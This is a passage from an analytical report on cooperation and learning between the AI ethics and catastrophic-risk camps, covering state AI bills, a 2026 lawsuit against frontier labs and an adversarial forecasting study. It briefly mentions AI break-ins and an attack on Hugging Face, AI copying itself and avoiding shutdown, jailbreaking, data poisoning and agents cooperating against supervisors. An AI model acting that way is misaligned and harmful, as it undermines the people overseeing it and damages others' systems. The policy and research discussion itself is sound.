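They are also unrepresentative of either camp. Sponsors look for organisations willing to add their names, and the list for SB 1047 includes a marketing company. University researchers seldom register positions on state bills, and American charities can do only limited lobbying, which is one reason groups set up separate action funds. People who work on legislation are probably more used to compromise than people who write critical essays, so lobbyists from the two camps may cooperate while many others remain hostile.

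Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53 that works on severe risks, wrote a joint letter with a coalition of technology equity groups, which is better evidence of cooperation than a list of supporters. The Legislature's analysis shows that they based their case on a report by experts Newsom appointed after his veto. They argued for transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and wider access to computing power. They mentioned biological attacks and loss of control, but they quoted the report's cautious description of the evidence and did not ask legislators to decide how likely extinction was.

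The two camps found it relatively easy to agree on disclosure. An ethics researcher who distrusts the companies and an extinction-risk researcher who distrusts the models can both want companies to publish their safety plans. Requiring a particular safety test would have been harder, since the camps would have had to agree on which danger was worth spending money to test for.

Most of the concessions made to pass the bill went to industry. To address opponents' concerns, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Losing the audits was a setback for both camps.

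SB 53 also provides for a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, if the state funds it. Three members would represent workers, and three would come from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The consortium could give members of the two camps a reason to keep meeting after the campaign ends.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers similar risks. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to have a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

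The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported New York's RAISE Act. More than 150 parents, some of whom had lost children to harms they blamed on chatbots or social media, also urged Hochul to sign it unchanged. The leading AI ethics institutes were much less visible in the campaign, so it looks more like an alliance between safety advocates and parents than one between the two camps.

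### Stopping Congress from overriding the states

The camps' interests coincided more closely in the fight over federal pre-emption, where a national law overrides state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed barring states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The proposal threatened both laws against biased hiring software and laws against catastrophic risks.

Kak testified against the proposal in the House of Representatives in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute and Encode also campaigned against it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

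The margin is weak evidence of either camp's influence, because state attorneys general from both parties, many Republican governors, children's advocates and musicians also objected. Shortly before the vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn had agreed to a five-year version with exemptions for some laws protecting children and performers. She abandoned the deal when critics complained that the exemptions were too weak. If she had kept to it, the opposition might have split, because some of its members would have got what they most wanted.

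In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order he criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination by name, but said that a future national standard should not override state laws on children's safety and data centres. The White House asked Congress for such a standard in March 2026. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Congress had still not regulated AI by mid-November, but thought this might change now that Democrats had won control of it. Meanwhile, Illinois and California kept passing AI laws.

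The alliance against pre-emption has not yet faced its hardest test, a proposal that would help one camp and hurt the other. For example, Congress could offer strict national audits for catastrophic risk in return for cancelling state laws on hiring software. Extinction-risk researchers would gain a stronger law, while ethics researchers would lose the ones they had worked for. If safety groups refused the offer, that would be better evidence of a lasting alliance than their opposition to a proposal that threatened both camps.

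### A lawsuit to stop frontier AI

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the children's online safety campaign group Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI.

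Their complaint uses the catastrophic-risk camp's central argument. Swenson quotes its objection that no other industry may treat unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all". The plaintiffs also warn of a permanent loss of control. The title of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists two more concrete dangers, bioweapons and cyberattacks.

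But the legal claims don't require proof that extinction is likely. The plaintiffs allege that the companies broke California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, such as computer systems. They point to past cyberattacks and say that responding to the danger has forced them to divert resources from other work.

Many ethics researchers have treated the companies' warnings of extinction as advertising. In the suit, Public Citizen and its partners instead quote the warnings as an admission that the companies' products are dangerous. A consumer group can do this however likely it thinks extinction is. The executives can tell the court that they don't believe the warnings, but if they do believe them, they are taking an enormous risk with other people's lives.

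The lawsuit still isn't a reconciliation. Public Citizen shares the ethics camp's concern about corporate power, but it has represented consumers against many industries and was never a leading participant in the dispute between the camps. None of the prominent AI ethics institutes is a plaintiff. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) also describes the plaintiffs simply as nonprofits.

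### Chatbots and data centres

Children's groups have become an important link between people working on present harms and those working on future ones. ParentsTogether Action supported both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Heat Initiative is suing over catastrophic risk. Groups have also cooperated on present harms. In January 2025 Encode, by then a regular ally of safety groups, joined the Tech Justice Law Project and the Young People's Alliance in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about Replika, a company that sells AI companions. The Young People's Alliance later supported SB 53. Again, most of the partners are campaigners for young people, and few are AI ethics researchers.

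The camps appear to have worked together less on data centres, though both have reasons to want fewer of them. Ethics researchers object to the electricity and water that data centres use, and people who fear extinction might want to limit the computing power available for training. Public Citizen connects the two concerns and has published work on the environmental harm from AI competition, but the camps do not appear to have campaigned together for a data-centre law. A general campaign against data centres would also be hard to reconcile with their support for CalCompute, which would need a data centre.

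### Is it easier to block a law than to write one?

| Measure | Catastrophic-risk camp | AI ethics camp and its allies | Kind of alliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI in the EU AI Act | Future of Life Institute in favour | AI Now, DAIR and AlgorithmWatch in favour | Constructive, in parallel | Adopted in 2024 |
| SB 1047 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund a sponsor, Future of Life Institute in favour | Encode Justice a sponsor, NOW and SAG-AFTRA in favour, Electronic Frontier Foundation in favour if amended, Mozilla against | Constructive | Vetoed in 2024 |
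| SB 53 | Secure AI Project a sponsor, Future of Life Institute in favour | Encode Justice a sponsor, Center for AI and Digital Policy and TechEquity Action in favour | Constructive | Signed in 2025 |
| RAISE Act | Hinton and Bengio in favour | Parents in favour, leading ethics institutes less visible | Constructive | Signed in 2025, after changes |
| Ten-year halt to state AI laws | Future of Life Institute and Encode against | AI Now against | Defensive | Removed in 2025, dispute continues |
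| Suit to halt new models | Alliance for Secure AI a plaintiff | Public Citizen and Heat Initiative plaintiffs | Defensive | Undecided |

There is a good reason to expect defensive alliances to be easier. A partner in a constructive alliance has to accept the whole bill, whereas an opponent needs only one serious objection. Suppose a bill has six disputed clauses, and an organisation has a 90% chance of finding each one acceptable, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. With twelve disputed clauses it falls to 28%, so the chance that the organisation has at least one objection rises from 47% to 72%. (These numbers are invented.)

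The fight over state laws fits this expectation, because AI Now and the Future of Life Institute could oppose the same proposal without agreeing on which state laws to keep. The lawsuit fits it too, since the plaintiffs are asking for a halt and do not have to agree on the conditions for resuming development.

The same advantage helped the opponents of SB 1047. Mozilla cared about open source, Lofgren about demonstrable risks, and investors about the cost to start-ups, but they could all oppose the bill without agreeing on an alternative. A camp that is good at joining defensive alliances may therefore often lose to those formed by other groups.

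But the evidence for the difference is thin. AI Now is the only leading ethics institute in the defensive cases above, and it also sided with the Future of Life Institute in Brussels, where both wanted new obligations. The proposed halt to state laws was also unusually broad, so we cannot tell whether the camps came together because they were blocking something or because so many different laws were at stake. A fight over pre-empting only laws like SB 53 would test these explanations, because the ethics camp would have much less to lose.

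### Does a bill about catastrophe lose the ethics camp?

Limiting a bill to catastrophic harm seems to lose it some support from the ethics camp, but not all. AI Now and DAIR helped lead the push for broad rules in the EU, but are not on the lists of supporters for either of California's narrow bills. But the Center for AI and Digital Policy and TechEquity Action supported SB 53 even though it doesn't cover discrimination. NOW supported SB 1047 because it expected women to suffer disproportionately in a catastrophe, so some organisations can fit extreme risks into their existing concerns.

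The institutes may have been absent for other reasons, such as having no staff in Sacramento or not wanting to appear beside Anthropic on a list of supporters. SB 53 may also have attracted more organisations than the first version of SB 1047 because it required less and posed less of a threat to open models. Its narrow definition of harm could still have put some people off.

It would also help to know whether safety groups support the ethics camp's bills. In 2024, alongside SB 1047, the legislature considered AB 2930, which would have required annual assessments of the automated tools used in important decisions about people. Comparing the two bills' final lists of supporters would show how many organisations backed both, and whether safety groups were asking for help with SB 1047 while staying out of the debate over AB 2930.

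## Has either camp changed its mind because of the other?

There is little public evidence that anyone in either camp has changed an important belief because of the other. The best-documented cases are small. A safety writer found a critic's argument less absurd after reading it, and a forecaster conceded to a rival that some of his old predictions had been wrong. Most people who have publicly changed their minds attribute the change to events instead.

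### What would count as learning

We should say that someone learned from a rival only if three things are true. The person stated one belief before and a different one afterwards. They kept the new belief, preferably where it brought them no advantage. The rival's evidence or arguments are a more likely cause of the change than the news, a deal or a new job.

News and a rival's argument can also change someone's mind together. Suppose the extinction-risk researcher told the ethics researcher two years ago that an AI would do something like the break-ins of 2026, and when the news came, she remembered his prediction and began to worry about loss of control. That should count as learning from him, because without his prediction she might have taken the break-ins for an ordinary security failure.

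The test will miss some learning, because people seldom credit their opponents and few organisations publish what they used to believe. Where these records are missing, learning is unproven, but it may still have happened.

### Eight weeks of polite disagreement

The most careful attempt to change people's minds about AI risk was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on what evidence would persuade them and look for it together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the collaboration, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023.

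The organisers recruited 22 people. Half were "concerned" participants, such as AI safety researchers, whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 above 10%. "Catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The other half were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament.

The participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. The sceptics read a series of essays on the risk, and most of them questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Moderators stepped in the few times an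 exchange turned combative.

| Estimated chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's estimates fell, but the participants' reasons suggest that this was mostly not because they learned from the other group. Six of the eleven lowered their estimates, and three of them credited government and public responses to AI. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a change in public opinion that had led to a statement by leading figures, probably the extinction statement of 30 May. A fourth better understood how often other species died out after humans appeared, and may have learned this from the discussions. A fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, and the sixth gave no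 reason.

The sceptics moved in no clear direction. Five raised their estimates and four lowered them, apart from one person who corrected a typing error.

Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Much of their disagreement was about timing. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The groups also trusted different kinds of reasoning. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and doubted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what had happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived.

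These sceptics are poor stand-ins for the AI ethics camp. Nine were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and two were experts in relevant fields. The organisers chose them for their low estimates and good reasoning, not for any work on discrimination or surveillance. The main question also couldn't measure whether the concerned group had learned anything about present harms.

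The result still matters for the moderate-conflict hypothesis. Most of the sceptics were generalists who presumably had no career or movement to defend, so conceding a point should have been easy. They also had time, a shared forum and polite opponents. If they still hardly changed their views, hostility can't be the only thing that stops people from changing their minds about extinction.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields rarely convert their participants either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that they or their opponent had changed a belief, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers too complicated to sort into either group. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but they often understood better when it held and when their opponent's did.

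### An essay by two sets of rivals

A joint essay from late 2025 involved people with closer ties to the ethics camp. In April of that year, Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a rival view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and objected to treating it like a separate species.

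Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven points on which Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* authors agree. They all think that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that independent auditors should regularly evaluate the most advanced models. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some of the authors went there looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find hardly any.

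The two sides had discovered that they already agreed on some points. This saves them some pointless arguments, but neither side had to give up a belief. A few of the points also don't settle the main dispute. For example, both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology until it can do virtually everything people can, and that life would not be normal if such an AI came into use within ten years, but they still disagree about whether that will happen.

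Kokotajlo and his two *AI 2027* co-authors did change one belief that year. Between the scenario's publication and the joint essay, Kokotajlo's median date for such an AI moved from 2028 to 2030, and his co-authors' moved from 2031 to 2033 and 2035. The later dates are closer to their rivals' view, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors attribute the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model.

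Kokotajlo made a clearer concession elsewhere. In 2021 he published a forecast of the next five years. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, write that his predictions about the technology proved "eerily accurate", but that his predictions about its effects on society were mostly in the wrong direction. He admitted this in a podcast discussion with one of them. The evidence came from events, though he accepted the point while talking to a rival. It is less clear whether he now forecasts social effects differently.

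Narayanan may have moved towards the other side. In their 2025 guide, he and Kapoor explained that they had said so little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own design, because they thought outside obstacles would stop it from leading to superintelligence. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference that his and Kapoor's framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, and that people should take that possibility seriously.

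This is mostly a change of emphasis. Narayanan and Kapoor had already admitted, in a passage the joint essay quotes, that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement. Narayanan also told the conference that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Platformer's *AI as Normal Technology, revisited* reports that he and Kapoor still think AI will take decades to transform society, and in October 2026 The Ezra Klein Show invited him to make the case again on *Intelligence Isn't Power*. His talks with the *AI 2027* authors might explain the new emphasis, but so might a year of rapid progress in AI.

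Narayanan and Kapoor only partly represent the ethics camp. Their book *AI Snake Oil* and newsletter of the same name dealt with the present effects of AI, which is the camp's subject. But in 2025 they announced that they would write less about those effects and more about the medium term, and they told readers not to mistake them for AI sceptics. They also agreed in the joint essay that AI's spread through the economy is generally good, which many ethics researchers would dispute. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Watters (2026) rejects their label for AI.

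### Changes of position

Häggström is the best example of a changed mind from within the camps, because he names both his earlier belief and what changed it. He says Émile Torres's arguments made it seem less absurd to him to group safety advocates with accelerationists. The change is small, since he still rejects Torres's conclusion, and it is about who is allied with whom rather than how dangerous AI is.

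Häggström learned something from Torres, however little, despite considering Torres malicious. In the same essay, he accuses Torres and Timnit Gebru of deceptively shortening a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton. They had cut the last 14 words, in which Hinton said that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention. Learning from such an opponent is unlikely but possible under the moderate-conflict hypothesis, which would be harder to defend if such cases turned out to be common.

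Häggström has also become less keen on using arguments about distant future generations in public. He still believes the arguments are valid, but he thinks ethics researchers will respond better if he says that AI could kill them and their families within years.

On the ethics side, the most promising candidate for a change of mind is the position paper that Loi and colleagues wrote for AlgorithmWatch in 2025. They reject AGI as the sole focus of debate, but they take long-term risks seriously and accept longtermism's basic moral claim that future people matter. They are also willing to borrow forecasting methods, as long as these don't crowd out justice and autonomy. These positions may be concessions to the other camp, but without an earlier statement in which AlgorithmWatch dismissed long-term risks, we can't tell whether it changed its mind or had always held these views.

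Critics could also have reconsidered the distraction claim when experiments failed to support it. Häggström cites an early experiment, run by Friedrich in 2023, in which people who had first encountered safety concerns were more willing to support work on ethics problems. Hoes and Gilardi later ran larger experiments. No prominent critic appears to have withdrawn the claim because of this research or published a detailed reply to it. Loi and colleagues repeated the claim in September 2025, but they applied it mainly to institutions, which the experiments did not test, so they could reasonably keep their view.

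The attack on Hugging Face changed some minds more visibly than any argument between the camps. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum admits to having doubted, deep down, until the attack, that extinction or serious loss of control was plausible within a few years. Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments had seemed intellectually convincing to this person in 2022, but not quite real. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, drew a different lesson from the attack, expecting "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". He is a sceptic about superintelligence and not a member of the ethics camp, but many ethics researchers could agree with him. Both writers drew their lessons from the attack rather than from a rival.

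| Candidate | Belief before and after | Did it last? | Cause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecasters in 2023 | On record | Unknown | Mostly events | One may have learned |
| *AI 2027* authors' dates | On record | Unknown | Events and modelling, by their account | Not shown to be learning from rivals |
| Kokotajlo on social effects | On record | Unknown | Events, raised in talk with a rival | Probably learned, on a minor point |
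| Narayanan on self-improvement | Small change of emphasis | Too early to say | Unclear | Unproven |
| Häggström on Torres's grouping | By his own account | Unknown | Torres's arguments | Learned, on a minor point |
| AlgorithmWatch on long-term risk | No earlier statement to compare | Unknown | Unclear | Unproven |

### Borrowed or reinvented?

A camp could also learn by adopting the other's ideas. The best evidence would be a researcher who takes up an idea that is new to them, uses it as its inventors meant it, and credits the other camp. Researchers may rarely give such credit, even when they have borrowed an idea. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when the two fields merely coexist, researchers can rediscover the other field's concepts and tools without citing them.

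Audits are a good example of how hard this is to judge. Ethics researchers developed methods for detecting bias, as well as datasheets and model cards, which document what went into a dataset or model and how it performs. Safety researchers have turned to risk assessments and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These all give an outsider something to check. But engineers wrote safety cases for other dangerous technologies long before AI safety researchers did, and accountants were auditing companies before either camp existed. Safety researchers may have learned from the ethics camp, but they could easily have got the same ideas from engineering.

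The catastrophic-risk camp's concern with concentrated power arose partly within the camp. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a paper from 2019, four years before the pause letter, in which Jess Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya weighed malicious use against concentration of power when considering how researchers should release their work. Whittlestone was already trying to bring the two fields together by then. Critics may also have influenced the Future of Life Institute, which took up the theme after they had complained for years about the power of AI companies.

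The two camps also mean somewhat different things by concentrated power. In a 2025 essay, the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse listed autocracies that depend on AI among the "grand challenges". Loi and colleagues object that the essay leaves out ecological risks. MacAskill and Moorhouse's fear of a future dictator seems to come more from their camp's interest in catastrophe than from critics of Google and Microsoft.

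The strongest candidate for a borrowed idea is the sociotechnical approach to safety, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. Ethics researchers had worked this way for years when, in 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson urged people working on AI safety to do the same. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that such calls may help explain why safety papers are about twice as likely as ethics papers to combine both fields' concerns without discussing the other field's views. They also find it unclear what "sociotechnical AI safety" means in practice, or how it differs from other safety research. Safety researchers have adopted the term, but it is uncertain how much of the method they have adopted.

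Kasirzadeh has proposed that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by accumulation, with many smaller harms gradually weakening society until it can't survive a shock. On this view, biased algorithms and loss of control are parts of one process, in which power grows more unequal and people lose their ability to act. The idea draws on both camps, but Kasirzadeh had worked on the ethics camp's subjects and signed the 2023 extinction statement, so it is weak evidence that either camp learned from the other. It would be better evidence if a safety researcher who had considered only sudden takeovers began to study slow collapse and credited her.

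Some subjects have moved in the other direction, from safety research to ethics research. Ethics researchers now study jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning (corrupting the data it learns from), both long-standing concerns of safety research. They may have learned about these subjects from safety papers, but they could also have heard about jailbreaking in the news in 2023.

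Researchers seem to mention a danger more readily than they adopt methods for dealing with it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared disengaged papers with the three groups that engage with the other field or combine its concerns with their own. In those three groups, 42% to 50% of papers treat discrimination and related harms as a risk, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. But only 18% to 25% work on measuring or reducing unfairness, compared with 30% of disengaged papers. The individual differences are not statistically significant, so the evidence for this pattern is weak.

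### Why has there been so little learning?

Conflict may be one reason the disagreement persists, but another may be that no available evidence can settle some of it. Participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study considered about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether, by 2030, an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if it could, and the concerned group would worry less if it couldn't. But on average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

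People with the same information can still give different numbers. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses the example of a die with a star on one face, two blank faces and three hidden ones. Someone who counts only the known star will put the chance of rolling a star at 1 in 6, while someone who counts every face that could have one will say 4 in 6. Neither can teach the other anything about the die, and only seeing the hidden faces would help. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly of this kind. This may explain part of the gap between 0.12% and 20%, but it can't explain all of it.

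The sceptics in the 2023 project said that theoretical arguments rarely moved them, but that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. The events of 2026 provided some evidence of that kind, and Rosenberg and colleagues could now ask the same 22 people for new estimates. If the sceptics' estimates have risen sharply, missing evidence was probably a larger obstacle than anything about the debate itself.

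Rivals may also consider different questions important. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power. Evidence that answered one group's question would often not have changed the other's mind. Likewise, Scott Alexander, another *AI 2027* author, considered recursive self-improvement a central question, but Narayanan and Kapoor did not. They declined to answer him point by point because they expected to talk past him in turn. Moderated conversations, which they had tried eight to ten times in a year, worked better because each side could ask what the other meant.

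The camps publish in different places, but this explains less than it seems to about why they haven't learned more from each other. A workshop did help the people who wrote the joint essay discover what they agreed on. However, the participants in the 2023 project shared a forum for two months and changed little. A shared venue may be necessary for learning without being enough.

The influence of funding and careers is harder to assess. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit that private funding and lobbying may be the main causes of open confrontation, but they did not study them. A safety researcher whose grant comes from a funder worried about extinction would have something to lose by deciding that the risk is negligible, as would an ethics researcher known for attacking AI hype who decided that it is large. The 2023 project had this problem too, since it was funded by Open Philanthropy, whose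 staff recommended people for the concerned group.

Colleagues' opinions matter too. For both groups in the project, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think that when a trusted peer changes their mind, people mainly take it as a sign of new evidence, though some may simply want to fit in. Either way, someone who hears a good argument from a rival may wait for a person on their own side to accept it first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that personality may also matter. The sceptics seemed more conscientious, and some early readers suspected that the concerned group was more open to new experiences.

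Häggström suggests psychological reasons why ethics researchers dismiss extinction. They may have joked about science fiction so often that they came to believe the jokes. People who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may also struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone. He calls this speculation, and he is assuming that he is right about the danger. An ethics researcher could just as easily speculate that people who enjoy hard technical problems prefer a danger they are qualified to address.

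## Which topics offer a way in with less conflict?

The two camps would probably learn more from each other about how to test an AI model than about how likely AI is to kill everyone. Researchers in both camps already study testing, and either side could concede a point about it without giving up a core belief. Experiments could also settle some disagreements about testing. Few other topics have all these advantages.

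### What a good entry topic needs

The framework's hypotheses about learning suggest four criteria for choosing a topic. Both camps must care about the topic, because rivals ignore each other when little is at stake. Both need expertise in it, since Weible and Nohrstedt require each side to have the technical resources for an informed debate. The dispute should concern secondary beliefs for at least one camp. Finally, data that both camps accept should be able to settle part of the dispute.

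The table scores each topic from 0 to 2 on each criterion. In the beliefs column, 2 means the dispute is secondary for both camps, 1 means it touches the core beliefs of one camp, and 0 means it touches the core beliefs of both. In the other columns, 2 means yes, 1 means partly, and 0 means hardly at all. A topic needs all four qualities, so the last column is the product of the scores, and a single zero rules the topic out.

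| Topic | Both care | Both have expertise | Secondary beliefs | Data could help | Product (0 to 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity of evaluations | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Clashes between safeguards | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Audits and incident reporting | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Open models | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Joint behaviour of many AI systems | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Whistleblower protection | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
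| Chatbot harms to children | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Public oversight under competitive pressure | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Concentration of power | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Whose values AI should follow | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of extinction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Longtermism | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores are rough judgements. Changing a 1 to a 2 doubles the product, so the order of the topics in the middle means little.

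Five of the topics come from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who looked for shared problems in the 163 papers that engage seriously with the other field or combine its concerns with their own. They recommend joint work on evaluations, safeguards, open models, groups of AI systems, and public oversight.

### Tests and safeguards

About three quarters of these papers discuss what evidence a claim about safety needs. The published percentages work out to 53 of 71 ethics papers and 70 of 92 safety papers, so the topic is almost equally common in both fields.

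The complaints are also similar. Ethics researchers point out that many benchmarks never define what they are supposed to measure, and that testing a model's answers can't show how they affect the people who read them. On the safety side, Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes, tools that check a model's internal activity for signs that a statement is true, and found that a probe might be detecting something much simpler, such as whether the sentence contains a negation. An ethics researcher who has seen vendors pass fairness tests on data they chose themselves would recognise the problem.

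*Studying People to Study AI*, a recent paper that covers both fields, collects experts' views on research with human participants. Such research could measure effects on people that ordinary benchmarks miss. The camps still disagree about which tests should come first when time and money are short, but a researcher can accept that a test is invalid without changing her priorities.

Safeguards are a promising topic because one camp's solution can cause the other camp's problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, and a proof that making a model both private and robust is harder than achieving either alone. About 69% of the 163 papers say that technical protections work only under certain conditions.

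Roytburg and Miller propose a shared benchmark that a model would pass only if it both resisted jailbreaking and treated different groups fairly. Suppose a new filter cuts successful jailbreaks from 20% to 5%, but increases refusals of harmless questions written in a minority dialect from 2% to 12%. (These numbers are invented.) The filter would pass a safety test but fail a fairness test. Seeing both results, safety and fairness researchers could look for a filter that did better on both. If none existed, they would still have to argue about whether the added protection justified the extra refusals, and about who should bear them.

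Robustness against attacks scores only 1 for interest because few researchers have combined the two subjects. None of the 91 papers that engage seriously with the other field works on it, while 20% of the disengaged papers do.

### Open models and groups of AI systems

The camps have different reasons to care about open models, which anyone can download and modify. Safety researchers mostly worry about misuse, because developers can't recall a model once people have copied it. Ethics researchers are more interested in who controls AI and who can afford it. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) argue that open models protect people from a company that suddenly changes its strategy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this work as drawing on both camps' concerns.

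Experiments can show how much more an open model helps an attacker than a search engine does, but they can't settle how much control a few companies should have in return for preventing attacks. An ethics researcher's view on corporate control is close to a core belief, which helps explain why groups such as Mozilla objected to SB 1047.

The risks from groups of AI systems would be a less contentious topic, but hardly anyone has started work on it. Only six of the 163 papers consider whether systems that are safe individually could be dangerous together. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) is one of the few works to raise the question, and its many authors include both Yoshua Bengio and Kasirzadeh.

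Both camps should care about flaws that many AI systems share. Suppose ten employers use different hiring tools, each of which wrongly rejects a qualified applicant 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten reject her is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same tool and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 10%. Likewise, a flaw shared by ten AI agents that run computer networks could make them all fail at once. The camps would probably still disagree about whether to study agents that happen to fail together or agents that deliberately cooperate against their supervisors.

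### Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

Public oversight appears in 13 of the 38 safety papers that build a bridge to ethics, but in only 1 of the 21 ethics papers that build a bridge to safety. It also appears in 7 of the 26 ethics papers that confront safety research. So ethics researchers care about oversight, but they tend to raise it when criticising safety research. Safety researchers who want allies on audits might find useful arguments in the ethics papers that criticise their field.

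The difficulty grows when oversight has to restrain competition between companies or countries. Writers on this subject largely agree that competition weakens safety precautions, but disagree about whether developers and states could make a credible agreement and enforce it. AI researchers have no special expertise in treaties or competition law, and companies can adapt to the rules they expect. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which has signatories from both camps, calls for an end to the race to superintelligence and for independent oversight instead of industry self-regulation, but it does not explain how to make rival countries comply.

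Incident reporting causes less conflict between the camps. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) announced that it was working with Florida's state agencies on a public form for reporting harm from AI, focusing on dangerous companion apps. The institute is best known for warning about extinction, but here it was helping to collect evidence of present harms. California's SB 53, by contrast, covers only catastrophic harm. The camps could still disagree about what counts as an incident and whether the public should see the reports.

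Such reports could show which harms are common, but they would provide little evidence about a disaster that has never happened, so audits and incident reporting score only 1 for data.

Each camp has its own reasons to protect whistleblowers, after what happened to Timnit Gebru at Google and Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI. Secure AI Project and a coalition of technology equity groups asked for whistleblower protection in their joint letter on SB 53.

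They would find it harder to agree on whom to protect and what those people may report. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protections. An ethics researcher who studies contract workers who label data for AI companies would see this as a serious gap, and she would also want to protect an engineer who reported biased hiring software. But this disagreement is secondary, since an extinction-risk researcher could accept both additions without worrying any less about losing control of AI. Employment lawyers know more than either camp about what makes such protections work.

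### Chatbots and children

In January 2026 OpenAI and the children's group Common Sense Media merged two competing ballot measures in California into one. The combined measure would have required companies to check users' ages and banned targeted advertising, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

Other advocates objected to the measure. In February Fairplay (2026), which campaigns against the commercial exploitation of children, issued a joint statement with Encode, a regular ally of safety groups. They welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead with the measure and said industry should not write its own rules for protecting children. In March the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure fully. EPIC (2026) says the measure's protections were too narrow and that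 it would have limited families' ability to sue.

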